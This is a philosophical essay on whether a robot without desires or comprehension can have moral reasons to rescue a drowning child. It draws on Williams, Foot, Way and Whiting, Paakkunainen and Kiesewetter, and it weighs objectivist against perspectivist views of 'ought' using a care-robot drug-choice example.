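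Ho cannot readily use the argument from blame, because he thinks it is pointless to resent a robot, which has no will. If wrongdoing always warrants blame, as the second premise holds, and blaming the robot makes no sense, then the robot did nothing wrong. To avoid this conclusion, Ho would have to restrict that premise to agents with wills. The argument might then show that the father has an external reason to save his daughter, but it would no longer apply to robots.

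The father's reason does not depend on his desires, but it may depend on his ability to understand what is happening to his daughter, which the robot lacks. So his case does not show that the robot, which has no desires, also has a reason. Williams's explanation doesn't apply to the robot either, because the robot has no wish for respect. Engineers could penalise a robot that learns from feedback until it started to rescue children, but that would change its future behaviour without showing that it had ignored a reason before.

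### Reasons that any desire would support

Schroeder suggests that some acts would serve any desire. If so, a Humean may be able to keep all three claims, because they conflict only if some possible set of desires would leave a person with no reason to avoid a wrong act. If every possible set would provide a reason, a change in a person's desires would only change which desires supported it.

Almost anything a person might want to do with her life gives her some reason to avoid being paralysed. She would still have this reason if she gave up mountaineering for gardening. But not every moral reason seems to follow from almost any set of desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court has convicted someone else of a crime that you committed. It is easy to imagine a set of desires that would give you no reason to confess.

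Schroeder's strategy does not apply to an agent with no desires. Ho's robot may be such an agent, if a programmed goal does not count as a desire. Even if saving the girl would serve every possible desire, such a robot would have no desire for it to serve, so Claim 1 implies that the robot has no reason to save her.

A Humean could reply that something without desires is not an agent, so moral absolutism does not apply to it. This reply is sensible for a Humean, who probably thinks that actions are by definition explained by desires. But then the robot's failure is not a wrong act, and Schroeder's strategy reconciles the three claims by excluding the robot. Ho cannot accept this reply because he counts the robot as a moral agent.

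Finlay has suggested a more conciliatory internalism, in which whether something counts as a reason depends on the concerns that matter in a conversation. People can correctly say that a victim's pain is a reason for a sadist to stop, because they take compassion for granted. The sadist can still ignore this reason without being irrational. On this view, bystanders at the pond could correctly say that the girl's danger is a reason for the robot to save her. But this would be true because of what *they* care about, and Ho presumably wants a reason the robot would have even if nobody at the pond cared.

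### Morality and etiquette

Foot begins with how people use the word "should". If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train home and then learn that he isn't going home, we take the advice back. But we do not take back a moral claim when we learn that someone has no interest in doing what is right. Many philosophers, following Kant, have inferred that morality gives everyone reasons to act regardless of what they want.

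Like moral rules, the rules of clubs and of etiquette apply even to people who don't care about them. Foot imagines a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The secretary would not take this back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing about his reputation there. The rule still applies to this member, but he may have no reason to obey it. So the fact that a rule applies to people regardless of their desires does not show that it gives them reasons to obey it.

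Defenders of moral rationalism therefore have to show that morality is different, and Foot thinks they have failed. In her view, people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and an immoral person need not do that. Someone who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". Foot suggests that morality may feel inescapable only because people teach it so strictly, much as someone can feel they are falling when they are not moving.

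The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that, although Foot compared morality with etiquette, she thought that facts about human life, rather than convention, determine morality's content. She also thought that people have reasons to pursue their own interests whether or not they want to, so in 1972 she did not fully accept claim 1 either. This makes her position somewhat unstable, because an externalist will ask why a man's own future pain gives him a reason regardless of what he wants but his daughter's pain does not.

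Foot's comparison suggests that the robot could be at fault by a moral standard even if it had no reason to save the girl. Suppose a moral norm requires anyone who can easily save a child to do so. The robot could easily have saved the girl and did not, so it broke the norm and is at fault by that standard. Its lack of concern for her is no excuse because, as Foot says, behaviour does not cease to offend against morality when the agent is indifferent.

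An internalist can therefore accept Ho's verdict that the robot is morally faulty but reject his explanation that it failed to do what normative reasons required. This makes internalism less of a threat to Ho than it first appears. He could instead say that the robot is at fault because it broke a moral norm, but he would then have to give up the idea that the girl's danger is a reason for the robot to act.

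This option depends on what "wrong" means. Parfit points out that people sometimes call an act wrong to mean there are decisive moral reasons against it. In that sense, an agent with no reasons cannot act wrongly. In other senses, a wrong act is blameworthy, or one the agent could not justify to others, or one that simply must not be done. Ho can hardly say the robot is blameworthy, but he could say it did something that must not be done.

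It also depends on whether the norm covers robots. If a dog wandered into the smoking room, the secretary would not accuse it of breaking the club's rules. Foot thinks people can use "should" in this unconditional way because of a background of teaching, and nobody has taught a parcel robot to be good. A town could adopt a standard requiring its robots to rescue children, and a robot that failed to do so would be at fault by that standard. But it is not obvious that this would be a *moral* fault. If thieves built a robot to steal wallets and it returned one, it would be at fault by their standard, but most people would approve of what it did.

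Foot later rejected her 1972 view. In her last published essay, she discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let the Nazis execute him rather than serve in the SS. She thought he had chosen rationally, and that any theory of rationality that implied otherwise must be mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she came to think that moral considerations give people reasons of their own, alongside self-interest and desire, because the standards of good practical reasoning depend on what human beings need. This view would give the indifferent father a reason to save his daughter, but it would not obviously give the robot one, because Foot's later standards apply to human beings as a kind of living thing, and a robot is not alive.

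## Must a reason be able to guide the agent it applies to?

Externalists think the indifferent father has a reason to save his daughter even though he doesn't want to. He could still come to act for that reason. A bystander might shout at him until he saw what her death would mean, and he might then jump in because she was drowning. Ho's robot could never act for a reason, since it does not comprehend any. So even someone who rejects everything Williams said about desire may doubt that the robot has a reason to act, on the grounds that reasons exist to guide agents and apply only to those they can guide.

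### What the constraint requires

The objection relies on the response constraint, the first premise in Williams's argument, which does not itself mention desire. In *Reasons and Guidance*, Way and Whiting state it as the claim that a fact is a reason for you to do something only if you can do it for that reason. As Robertson explains, the idea is that a reason favours a particular agent's actually doing something, so that agent must be able to act in light of it.

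Joseph Raz thinks that if a fact is a reason to do something, it must be possible for people to do it for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain what they did. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, and it can explain why commuters carry umbrellas. If it is enough that someone could act for the reason, Raz's condition is no threat to Ho, because the girl's danger could explain why a lifeguard jumped in. It threatens him only if the agent who has the reason must be able to act for it.

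Way and Whiting consider a version of the constraint that requires only that *someone* could act for the reason. They doubt that this version captures the idea that reasons guide. A reason that met only this condition might be as useless to the agent as a guidebook is to a tourist who can't read its language. The girl's danger seems to be useless to the robot in this way.

There are also different views about how a reason must be connected with motivation:

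- A reason ought to move the agent who has it, at least if it is decisive.
- A reason can move the agent who has it.
- Both: the agent could deliberate well, and a decisive reason would move her if she did.

A robot that comprehends no reasons fails the last two conditions. It presumably fails the first too, since it makes little sense to say that something ought to deliberate in a way it cannot. Philosophers have offered different counterexamples to the conditions that use "can" and "ought".

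### The surprise party

Mark Schroeder's counterexample concerns Nate, who loves successful surprise parties and hates all others. His friends are hiding in his living room to surprise him, which seems to be a reason for him to go in. But he cannot go in for that reason, because if he believed there was a surprise party, it would no longer surprise him and the reason would disappear. Rossi (2021), in *Elusive Reasons and the Motivational Constraint*, calls this a blindspot reason, because it consists in a truth that Nate could not believe without making it false. Ordinary ignorance can also prevent a reason from guiding someone, but in that case others can tell the person what they don't know.

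Some defenders of the constraint deny that the party is a reason for Nate to go in. Paakkunainen (2017), in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, suggests that people who think it is may have noticed a different reason. The party may be a reason for Nate to be glad afterwards, or for his friends to send him in. Nate may also have another reason to go in, such as that he would enjoy himself, and he could act for that reason.

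Caldas (2024), in *Normative reasons and motivational capacities*, replies that one can find facts like these alongside almost any reason. In Williams's example, the petrol in the glass is a reason for the man not to drink it. It is also a reason for him to be glad if someone stops him, but nobody concludes from this second reason that the first doesn't exist.

Caldas then changes Schroeder's case so that the party settles what Nate ought to do. It is Nate's birthday, and the alternative to going home is a dull family lunch at his grandmother's, where everyone has forgotten the date. If he goes to the lunch and hears about the party the next day, he will think that he should have gone home. He seems right, and the party seems to explain why. This is fairly persuasive, though a defender could say that the reason was how much he would have enjoyed himself, and that the party only explains that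 enjoyment.

Elusive reasons like Nate's are a problem both for people who define reasons in terms of what would be good and for people who, like Broome, think reasons explain what agents ought to do. *Explanationism About Reasons and Guidance* (2026) argues that views of the second kind also imply that there are elusive reasons, although they have seemed to exclude reasons that cannot motivate anyone.

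### Captain Sullenberger

Julia Markovits challenges the claim that reasons *ought* to move people with the example of Captain Sullenberger, who landed his plane without thinking about his passengers' lives. He could have thought about them, but it was probably better that he didn't. A surgeon, too, may operate better if she isn't thinking about the life at stake. Markovits concludes that it is sometimes better if our reasons don't motivate us.

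Paakkunainen answers by separating Sullenberger's decision to attempt an emergency landing from his choices in carrying it out. The passengers' lives were a reason to attempt the landing, and attempting it for that reason would have been good deliberation. Once he was bringing the plane down, facts about how it was behaving gave him reasons to choose one manoeuvre over another. A skilled pilot can respond to such facts quickly and automatically and still be responding to reasons. If thinking about the passengers would make a pilot panic, the panic would be a failure to deliberate well.

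This answer seems right about Sullenberger, and it also explains why his case gives Ho little support. Like the father who jumps in without stopping to think, Sullenberger understood what was at stake. He could have explained a minute earlier why he had to land the plane, but the robot could not have explained with any understanding why it had to save the girl.

### Abilities in general and abilities here and now

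Way and Whiting try to keep the response constraint without denying that surprise parties can be reasons. They distinguish two senses of "able". Without a racket, the tennis player Andy Murray can't serve here and now, but he still has a general ability to serve. They think having a reason requires only a general ability to respond to that sort of reason in that sort of way.

The distinction helps with another of Schroeder's cases. Joel's career, marriage and friends keep him in Los Angeles, but his favourite ice cream is available only in Madison, Wisconsin. That is a very weak reason for him to move there. He cares so much about his life in Los Angeles that he could not bring himself to move for ice cream. He still has the general ability to go to places because they sell ice cream he likes, and he would use it if he were already in Madison.

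In Way and Whiting's version of the surprise party case, Beth, the guest, cannot act on the fact that there is a surprise party at her home. But she can go into a house because a surprise gift is waiting for her, or take the number 10 bus because it goes to the bowling alley. So she can act on the fact that doing something would promote something she loves, and the party is a reason for her to go home because going home would do that. On their account, an agent needs to be able to act on the kind of fact that explains why something is a reason for her.

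They support this broad account with the case of Elliot, who lacks the concept of iron. The fact that spinach contains iron seems to be a reason for him to eat it. He cannot eat it for that specific reason, but he can eat things because they are good for him.

In *Way and Whiting on Elusive Reasons*, Rossi objects that Elliot's case does not show that a broad ability is enough. Someone who speaks only English is able, in a loose sense, to speak French, because she could learn it. In the same sense, Elliot is able to eat spinach for the reason that it contains iron, because he could learn what iron is. So a narrower constraint, which requires the ability to act for this very reason, also gives the right result about Elliot. But it still conflicts with the surprise party case, because Beth would lose the reason if she learned about the party. Rossi adds that it is hard to see how someone could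 respond to a fact as a reason if she could never act on that fact.

Neither side's account clearly implies that the robot has a reason. Way and Whiting can say Beth has a reason because she responds to so many similar ones. Rossi's loose sense of "able" might include a robot that engineers could upgrade to comprehend reasons. But Way and Whiting distinguish having an ability from being able to acquire it. For example, someone who could learn Mandarin can't yet read a warning sign written in it.

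### Guidance through someone else

Neil Sinclair defends the constraint by changing what it takes to act for a reason. As Rossi explains, Sinclair imagines that Nate's friend LeTrain knows about the party but tells Nate only that he has a reason to go into the living room. Nate trusts him and goes in. Sinclair claims that Nate has acted for the reason that there is a party there, because LeTrain recognised this as a reason for Nate and that recognition led Nate to act.

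If Sinclair is right, Ho has a simple answer to the objection. The designers could recognise that a child's danger is a reason for the robot to rescue her, and they could write software that makes it do so. The robot could then act for a reason that only its designers comprehend.

Rossi argues that Sinclair's account has odd results. Suppose the party is tomorrow morning and LeTrain wants to get Nate, who is drunk, home to sleep. LeTrain calls an Uber and tells Nate that it will take them to another bar. Sinclair's account seems to imply that Nate gets in the car for the reason that it will take him home, even though he thinks it won't.

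In another of Rossi's cases, a demon will injure someone unless a party surprises Nate in the next half-hour. LeTrain knows this but tells Nate only that he has a reason to go into the living room. Nate deserves no moral credit for preventing the injury, because he does not know that anything moral is at stake. It is more natural to say that LeTrain acts for the reason and Nate just follows his advice. Likewise, the designers act for a reason when they program the robot to save children, but it does not follow that the robot does.

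Paakkunainen raises a further problem about relying on advisers. If an adviser is wrong, and the person she advises could not have worked out the right answer himself, then criticising him for following the advice would be inapt. Criticising a robot whose designers overlooked drowning children would be inapt for the same reason. Sinclair's account therefore helps Ho least when the designers caused the robot's failure, as they may have done at the pond.

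### One reason or all of them

Even if the surprise party refutes the response constraint, we can't infer much about the robot. Nate regularly responds to other reasons, and only the peculiar content of this one prevents him from responding to it, whereas the robot comprehends no reasons at all.

Even Caldas, who rejects every prominent version of the constraint, offers a weaker principle, that there is a reason for someone to do something only if she can do it for *some* reason or other. For example, the fact that being six feet tall would make someone happy is not a reason for him to be six feet tall, because being a certain height is not something he can do for reasons. Nate can go home because a friend advised him to, so the principle allows the party to be a reason for him to go home. But if acting for a reason requires comprehension, the robot cannot save the girl for any reason, and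 the principle implies that it has no reason to save her.

Some cases fall between Nate and the robot. Robertson discusses Elijah Millgram's example of Archie, who is too insensitive to see how he upsets people. The fact that he will upset the mourners at a funeral is a reason for him to stay away, but he is too insensitive to appreciate it. If he were sensitive enough, he would not upset them. Archie can't grasp any reasons of this kind, not just this one. If he can still have them, it may seem arbitrary to deny reasons to a robot that can't grasp reasons of any kind.

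But Archie can still stay away because a friend asks him to, or because it is raining. Similarly, the chess rule against castling out of check applies to a learner who has never heard of it, because she is playing chess, but not to a cat that knocks over the pieces, which isn't playing.

A chess program is a better comparison for Ho. It may understand nothing about chess, but it can make an illegal move, and commentators may say that it had a good reason to castle. Perhaps something can have reasons by taking part competently in an activity, even if it doesn't understand them. But the commentators may mean only that castling would have helped the program to win. They might also say that a plant has a reason to grow towards the light, without thinking that the plant could have failed to respond to a reason.

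### What can we demand of a robot?

Paakkunainen argues that reasons require some capacity to deliberate because they can make demands on people. A simplified version of the argument is:

1. If reasons demand that someone do something, it must be reasonable, under some conditions, to expect her to do it.
2. This is reasonable only if she could be in a condition that equips her to do what the reasons demand, and not just by luck.
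3. If she fails without an excuse, people can aptly criticise her. This makes sense only if that condition is one in which she responds rationally to her situation.
4. The condition that best equips her is that of deliberating well about the reasons themselves.

This supports the version of the constraint that combines "ought" and "can". The "could" in step 2 is quite weak. A cruel person can have a reason to be kind even if nothing in his present psychology would lead him to act for it. But Paakkunainen finds it plausible that only minimally rational agents, those that can act on considerations, have reasons. Bugs are well equipped to do various things, but people don't criticise them for failing to do what a situation demands. Nor can anyone demand that a rock do better, even if it is a bad doorstop.

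One objection is that people often do better by following rules of thumb than by considering all their reasons. Paakkunainen replies that such rules sometimes lead people astray, and that someone who deliberated well would then be better equipped. This reply is less convincing for a robot, because good software might let it save children more reliably than any human who deliberates.

Ho could therefore reject step 3. If the robot is well equipped to save the girl and doesn't, people can criticise it as faulty whether or not it can deliberate. But people can criticise a smoke alarm as faulty too, so he needs a kind of criticism that goes beyond saying that the robot performed badly. Paakkunainen also has a problem, and admits that it is hard to explain this kind of criticism without already mentioning reasons and deliberation. So someone who finds it natural to make demands on robots may not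 be convinced by the argument.

An example that Paakkunainen adapts from Broome helps to explain why people might agree with Ho that the robot ought to have saved the girl. In the example, Alex ought to receive a large reward. The demand is on someone else to reward her, so nobody should criticise Alex if she doesn't get it. Similarly, it may be true that the robot ought to have saved the girl only because somebody ought to have made sure that it would.

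### People who cannot swim

Ho remarks that people who cannot swim have no reason requiring them to jump in. If being unable to swim removes a reason, why doesn't being unable to comprehend reasons remove one too?

He might reply that only physical abilities matter. But a man who has never learned to swim may be as strong as a lifeguard and lack only the skill. Another man might swim well but be so terrified of ponds that he cannot make himself go in. If the first man has no reason that requires him to jump in, it is hard to see why the second does. One could say that terror excuses the second man without removing his reason, but Paakkunainen doubts there is a neat way to tell which obstacles remove a reason and which only excuse.

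A better reply is that an inability removes a reason only if it prevents the agent from *doing* what the reason favours. Way and Whiting distinguish the principle that an agent with a reason must be able to act as it favours from the response constraint, which says that the agent must be able to act *for that reason*. Ho's remark about swimming commits him only to the first principle. Terror and not knowing how to swim both prevent a rescue, but a robot could pull a child out of a pond without understanding why it should. So he can consistently say that the robot has a reason to rescue the child and the non-swimmer does not.

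This reply works only if the robot is able to save the girl. A machine with strong arms but no software for entering water is like the man who never learned to swim. Engineers could add the software, but by Ho's own standard no reason requires the robot to go in now. A robot that can fetch a ball from a pond but has no instruction to fetch children is more like an indifferent lifeguard, and Ho could say that it is able to help. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a robot lacks a goal or an ability. This is awkward for Ho, who wants the robot's reasons not to depend on what its designers made it care about.

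Being able to bring about a good result is also not enough for having a reason to do so. Way and Whiting imagine that Lilian's garden is dry. It would be good if she turned on the sprinkler or if it rained, but only Lilian, not the clouds, has a reason to water the garden. Similarly, Jessica could join the basketball team if she grew taller. She can grow taller, but she has no reason to, because growing is not something she can do for reasons. The response constraint explains both cases. If Ho rejects it, he needs another explanation of why the robot has reasons and the clouds have none.

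### Is it enough to register the facts?

An obvious difference is that the robot can register what is happening and act on it. If it is working properly, it pulls the child out because it has detected her. Perhaps this is all the guidance a reason has to provide.

The way philosophers describe acting for a reason gives this some support. Caldas distinguishes two views. On the first, the agent need only believe a fact that is a reason and be caused to act by that belief in the right sort of way. On the second, the agent must also regard the fact as a reason. If a robot's record of what its cameras show counts as a belief, the robot may meet the first view's conditions. It could then act for reasons, and meet even the original response constraint, without comprehending those reasons.

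An example from Way and Whiting suggests that more is needed. An arachnophobe sees a web in the window and concludes that a spider is nearby. The web is good evidence, but he would draw the same conclusion from any premises about spiders. He bases his belief on a fact that is a reason for it, but he does not respond to that fact *as* a reason. Likewise, a robot that grabbed anything pink in the water might save a girl in a pink swimsuit, but it would also grab an inflatable flamingo.

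Their positive suggestion is more helpful to Ho. They think one way to respond to a fact as a reason is to use an ability that matches the explanation of why it is a reason. The girl's being in the water is a reason to pull her out because she will die otherwise. A robot that predicted who would come to harm, and chose its actions to prevent it, would have such an ability. It would leave the flamingo alone, and would also free a man from a burning car. It isn't obvious that it would need emotions or consciousness to do this.

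Way and Whiting are not sure that such an ability is always enough. They also describe it in terms of reasoning, and a critic may say that no mindless machine can reason. Even if the suggestion works, it does not vindicate Ho's argument, because he says that the robot's reasons do not depend on any of its psychological features. On the suggested account, the robot would have a reason only because it could predict harm and act to prevent it, and a cruder machine beside the same pond would have none.

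### Trees, tigers and infants

A tree may register a drought and react by shedding its leaves, but nobody thinks a tree has a reason to save the girl. Registering a fact and reacting to it is therefore not enough for having moral reasons. The example does not count against Ho, because a tree cannot save her.

A tiger is a harder case for Ho. Tigers swim well, and one that saw the girl could probably drag her to the bank. Yet few people would say that her danger is a reason for the tiger to save her, or that the tiger is morally at fault if it does not. Ho cannot say that the tiger lacks reasons because it has no emotions or consciousness, since it presumably has both and his robot has neither. He could say that the tiger, unlike the robot, cannot behave as morality requires across a wide range of situations. That is plausible, but he would then be conceding that having moral reasons requires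 some general capacity.

Suppose a baby sits within reach of a button that would summon a lifeguard. She could press it, but she is not at fault if she doesn't, and she doesn't seem to have a reason to. Paakkunainen says that demands and criticism do not apply to very young infants any more than to bugs. The baby will learn to comprehend reasons in a few years, so she can already act for them in the sense that an English speaker who hasn't learned French can speak it. If that sense were enough, she would have a reason to press the button now. So if having a reason requires a general capacity to respond to reasons, the agent must already have that capacity.

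These comparisons don't settle which capacity matters, because the tree, the tiger and the baby all lack both candidates:

| Agent | Could help the girl | Reliably conforms to moral reasons | Comprehends reasons | Has a reason to help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | No | No | No | No |
| Tiger | Yes | No | No | Apparently not |
| Baby by the button | Yes | No | No | Apparently not |
| Decent adult who can swim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
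| Ho's robot | Yes | Yes, in general | No | Disputed |

The case of the indifferent father suggests that reliable conformity is not necessary, at least for agents who comprehend reasons. Externalists think he has a reason to save his daughter even though he may never do what morality requires of him. If so, it is harder for Ho to use the tiger's bad behaviour to explain why it has no such reason. Ho would have to say that either comprehending reasons or reliably conforming to them is enough, and explain why reasons apply to an agent that behaves well without understanding them.

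## Does it matter what the robot could know?

Ho's robot sees the girl drowning. Suppose instead that it is sweeping the path beside the pond when she slips under silently, and the water is too murky for its cameras to pick her up. She is in as much danger as in Ho's case, and the robot is as able to pull her out. If her danger is a reason for the robot whatever is going on inside it, the robot seems to have the same reason to save her and to be failing to act on it. Many philosophers would not accept this even about a human lifeguard, because they think that facts an agent has no way of finding out can't affect what that agent ought to do.

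### All the facts, or only the accessible ones

Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a man who comes home at nine every evening and flips the switch in his hallway. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, calls him Billy. One evening, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, flipping the switch causes a small flash of lightning in his neighbour Alice's house, which badly burns her.

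Thomson thinks that Billy ought not to have flipped the switch. As an objectivist, she holds that what someone ought to do depends on all the facts, including those he couldn't know. Scanlon and others think that Billy did nothing impermissible. They are perspectivists, who hold that only facts an agent could know affect what he ought to do. Both sides can agree that Billy acted rationally and was blameless. Objectivists therefore have to accept that a person can violate a moral obligation while being entirely rational and blameless.

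Objectivists accept that ignorance can matter. A journalist may have to double-check a story that she could have published at once if she had been certain of it, and a robot with mud on its lens may have to clean it before going on patrol. But objectivists think that the robot ought to clean the lens even if it has no way of detecting the mud.

Way and Whiting, in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, describe two ways to be a perspectivist while holding that reasons are facts. On the first, a fact outside an agent's perspective is not a reason for that agent. Kiesewetter prefers this version, and borrows Dancy's image of an "epistemic filter" that a fact must pass through to become a reason. On the second, a fact outside the agent's perspective is still a reason, but it has no bearing on what the agent ought to do.

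The second version suits Ho better because he could still say that the girl's danger is a reason for the robot to go into the murky pond, though not one that *requires* it to go in. On the first version, her danger is only a potential reason until it becomes accessible to the robot.

### Three drugs

Some perspectivists appeal to the response constraint, since nobody can act for a reason she is unaware of. A better-known argument comes from a case of Frank Jackson's, in which a doctor has to treat a patient's minor skin complaint. Suppose a care robot has to choose the treatment instead. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it completely. Drug B will cure it completely and drug C will kill the patient, but the robot cannot tell which of these two is which.

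To make the comparison concrete, let a partial cure be worth 80, a full cure 100 and the patient's death −1,000. As far as the robot can tell, B is equally likely to cure or kill, so its expected value is:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450

C has the same expected value as B, while A is worth 80. B would be the better bet only if the robot were more than about 98% sure that B was the cure. The exact numbers don't matter much, because death is far worse than a lingering rash on any sensible values. A more cautious rule, which compares only the worst possible outcomes, also favours A.

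Almost everyone agrees that giving A is the only responsible choice. But objectivism implies that the robot ought to give B, because B is in fact the cure. The robot can even work out that A is *not* what it objectively ought to give, since one of B and C would be better. Kiesewetter (2011) argues in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* that a rational doctor who believed objectivism would therefore have to avoid A and gamble with the patient's life. Engineers could make the same mistake by programming the robot to choose whichever drug is most likely to be best. B and C each have a 50% chance of being best and A has none, so the robot would never choose A.

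Objectivists usually reply by separating what an agent ought to do from what people should blame it for. On their view, the robot ought to give B, but giving B would be reckless and giving A would be blameless. Kiesewetter objects that this reply doesn't explain how anyone could be guided to give A. If the doctor asks herself what she ought to do, the objectivist answer is to give a drug she cannot identify.

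This objection may prove too much. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) discusses Holly Smith's argument that evidence can be as useless to an agent as hidden facts. Suppose the patient's blood type shows that B is the cure. The robot has his blood type on file and a copy of the relevant study, but its software never connects the two. The available evidence then favours B, yet the robot is in no better position to choose B safely than before.

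Mason accepts this and defends a form of perspectivism on other grounds. She thinks giving B is wrong because morality itself forbids taking a serious risk with a patient's life to cure a rash. What counts as a serious risk depends on what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances, not on what this agent believes or can work out. Her argument is more useful to Ho than Kiesewetter's, because Ho's robot does not comprehend reasons and so would not be guided by them on any view, but it can still take risks with people's lives.

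### Several senses of "ought"

Some philosophers think that both sides are right because "ought" has several senses. The robot ought to give B relative to all the facts, but A relative to its evidence. Mason agrees that people use the word in different ways for different purposes. Suppose a doctor gives A and later discovers that blood type determines which drug works. She may say that B would have been the right choice, because she wants to do better next time. Her patient may say that she was right to give A, because he wants his doctors to be rational.

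Designers need both senses. When they write the robot's software, they don't know which drug will cure a given patient, so they can only give it a rule that responds to evidence. When they review its record, they should ask what would have been best given all the facts, because the answer shows what the robot needs to detect. In the example, a test that identified the cure would raise the expected value of treatment from 80 to 100, so the test is worth using if its downsides total less than 20 on the same scale.

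The evidence-relative sense is usually the right one to use when criticizing an agent. Suppose the robot gives B and the patient recovers completely. The hospital should still take the robot out of service, because it will probably kill someone if it keeps choosing drugs this way. If it gives A, nobody can fairly criticize it for leaving the patient with a mild rash.

Advice is a harder case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who deliberate and seek advice may be trying to discover what someone ought to do relative to all the facts. Suppose a pharmacist knows that B is the cure and messages the robot that it ought to give B. If she means only that B is best relative to *her* information, she isn't contradicting anyone who says that the robot ought to give A relative to its own. Kiesewetter thinks this can't be right, because an adviser is supposed to answer the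 question that the person seeking advice has in mind.

He solves this by making what an agent ought to do at a given time depend on the evidence available to it *at that time*. The pharmacist's message is true because, by the time the robot has to act, the message will have given it the evidence it needs. If a faulty filter discards the message, the robot still ought to give B, because the evidence was available and it failed to use it. But if the message looks like a forgery and the robot has no way to check it, it ought to give A. These results seem right in all three cases, and a hospital would probably want to use this standard.

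Perspectivists and objectivists often reject the compromise because someone deciding what to do needs a single answer. A doctor can believe that she ought to give A in one sense and B in another, but she can't rationally intend to do both. This is a good reply for the doctor, but Ho's robot does not ask itself what it ought to do. Its designers need the single answer, because they have to choose one rule for it to follow. So it is easier to accept several senses of "ought" for the robot than for the doctor, as long as its designers know which one they are using.

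### Belief, sensor record and available evidence

If what the robot ought to do depends on its perspective, its psychology may seem to matter after all. Gibbons (2010), in *Things That Make Things Reasonable*, gives a strong argument for this. In his example, you checked last night and found you had no milk. While you slept, an intruder put some in your fridge and left no other trace. Gibbons thinks you now have a good reason to go to the shop. But the reason cannot be that you are out of milk, because you aren't. He finds it natural to conclude that reasons for action are psychological states, or facts about them. If that is true of all reasons, Ho is wrong, because a robot without a mind would have no reasons.

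Other perspectivists resist this step. Bruno (2025), in *Perspectivism and Rights*, imagines a host who is about to spoon sugar into a guest's tea, unaware that someone has poisoned the sugar. Her belief that the jar contains pure sugar is false, so on Bruno's version of perspectivism its content can't be a reason. But the jar does say "sugar" and has always contained sugar before, and these facts can be reasons. Likewise, your reason to go to the shop may be that the fridge was empty when you last looked. This kind of perspectivism limits which facts are reasons without treating reasons as states of mind.

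Whether the limit itself involves a mind depends on what it takes for a fact to be within an agent's perspective. There are at least three possible standards for a robot: what it believes, what its sensors have recorded, and what evidence was available to it. They can give different results at the pond:

| Case | Does the robot believe she is there? | Is she in its sensor record? | Was evidence of her available? |
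|---|---|---|---|
| Its software identifies a child in the camera image | Yes, if it has beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| She is clearly visible in the image, but its software labels her a log | No | Yes | Yes |
| It records a splash and a scream but does not turn its camera | No | Only the sounds | Yes |
| She is silent and invisible under murky water | No | No | No |

The first standard is the only one that clearly requires a mind, and it is the least plausible. As Kiesewetter points out, it seems to let people escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. Mason mentions Michael Zimmerman's objection that an agent with no beliefs about what is best would have no obligations under this standard. Ho's robot may well be such an agent. On a lenient account of belief, its record of a child in the water might count as a belief that she is there, but the robot may still have no beliefs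 about what is best to do.

A sensor record doesn't require a mind, since even a thermometer can keep one. A formal theory from computer science suggests how such a record could help determine what a robot ought to do. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) defines a subjective "ought" by grouping together situations that an agent cannot tell apart. One action is subjectively better than another if it is no worse in any of these situations and better in at least one. The paper describes the groups in terms of knowledge, but an engineer could define them by the robot's sensor readings, grouping two situations together whenever they would produce the same readings.

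In one example, an agent can bet on whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails. A correct bet wins €10 and an incorrect one wins nothing. If refraining from betting also pays €10, the agent subjectively ought to refrain, because refraining is never worse than betting and may be better. If refraining pays only €5, the theory doesn't require the agent either to bet or to refrain, since either could turn out better.

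The drug case has the same structure as this second version. Drug A is better than B if B is the poison and worse if B is the cure, so the theory permits all three drugs, including the two that may kill the patient. To exclude those two, designers would have to add probabilities and compare expected values, as in the calculation above. The robot still wouldn't need a mind, but the probabilities would need a source other than raw sensor readings.

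The sensor record by itself is also too narrow a standard. A robot that hears a scream and keeps sweeping has no image of the girl, but it could have turned its camera. That is a good reason to prefer the third standard, which is based on the evidence that was available.

Available evidence is less obviously independent of the mind. Kiesewetter describes it as the facts a person would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly. On this view, a robot with no rational capacities would have no evidence. Mason's reasonable agent raises a similar problem, because it isn't clear what a reasonable robot would be like. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), people are good at judging what another person should have known because they share so much experience with that person, but they probably can't do the same for an algorithm. A court would therefore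 need experts to explain what the "common algorithm" should know.

Still, the experts could answer this question without attributing a mind to the machine, by asking what a competently designed robot with the same sensors, computing power and time would have detected. This standard might be higher than the human one. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) speculates that artificial agents may have greater moral obligations than humans to hold certain beliefs, because they can process and remember more. Even if robots have no beliefs, a similar point applies to detection. A robot whose thermal camera can pick out a child in the dark may have evidence available to it that no lifeguard beside the pond could have had.

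### How much independence is left?

Objectivism does not undermine Ho's claim, because on this view the girl's danger is a reason for the robot even when nothing could have revealed it. But Ho also assumes that a moral agent is at fault whenever it fails to do what normative reasons require. Together, these claims imply that a household robot would be morally at fault for flipping Billy's switch. Ho could say that unavoidable ignorance excuses the robot. Whether the robot is at fault would then depend partly on what it could have detected, even though its reasons do not.

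The evidence-relative view allows almost as much independence. The robot's reasons would depend on its sensors and computing power, but not on its desires, emotions or ability to comprehend reasons. If experts can say what evidence was available without mentioning a mind, Ho can still hold that these reasons do not presuppose any psychological features. He may even need a view like this, because he says that a robot's reasons include facts about *potential* harms. In the drug case, B is perfectly safe relative to all the facts, so the potential harm of giving it is a risk relative to some body of evidence.

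Some moral facts may not depend on the robot's evidence, even if its reasons do. Bruno argues that people's rights do not depend on what others could know. A man might read his flatmate's diary because her twin impersonated her and gave him permission. Even if he never suspected that she had a twin, he still infringes her right to privacy, and he may owe her an explanation or compensation. Bruno concludes that perspectivists should allow obligations that give the agent no reason to act. On this view, if a robot flips the switch, Alice may have a claim to compensation, presumably against the robot's owner, even if the robot had no reason to leave the switch alone.

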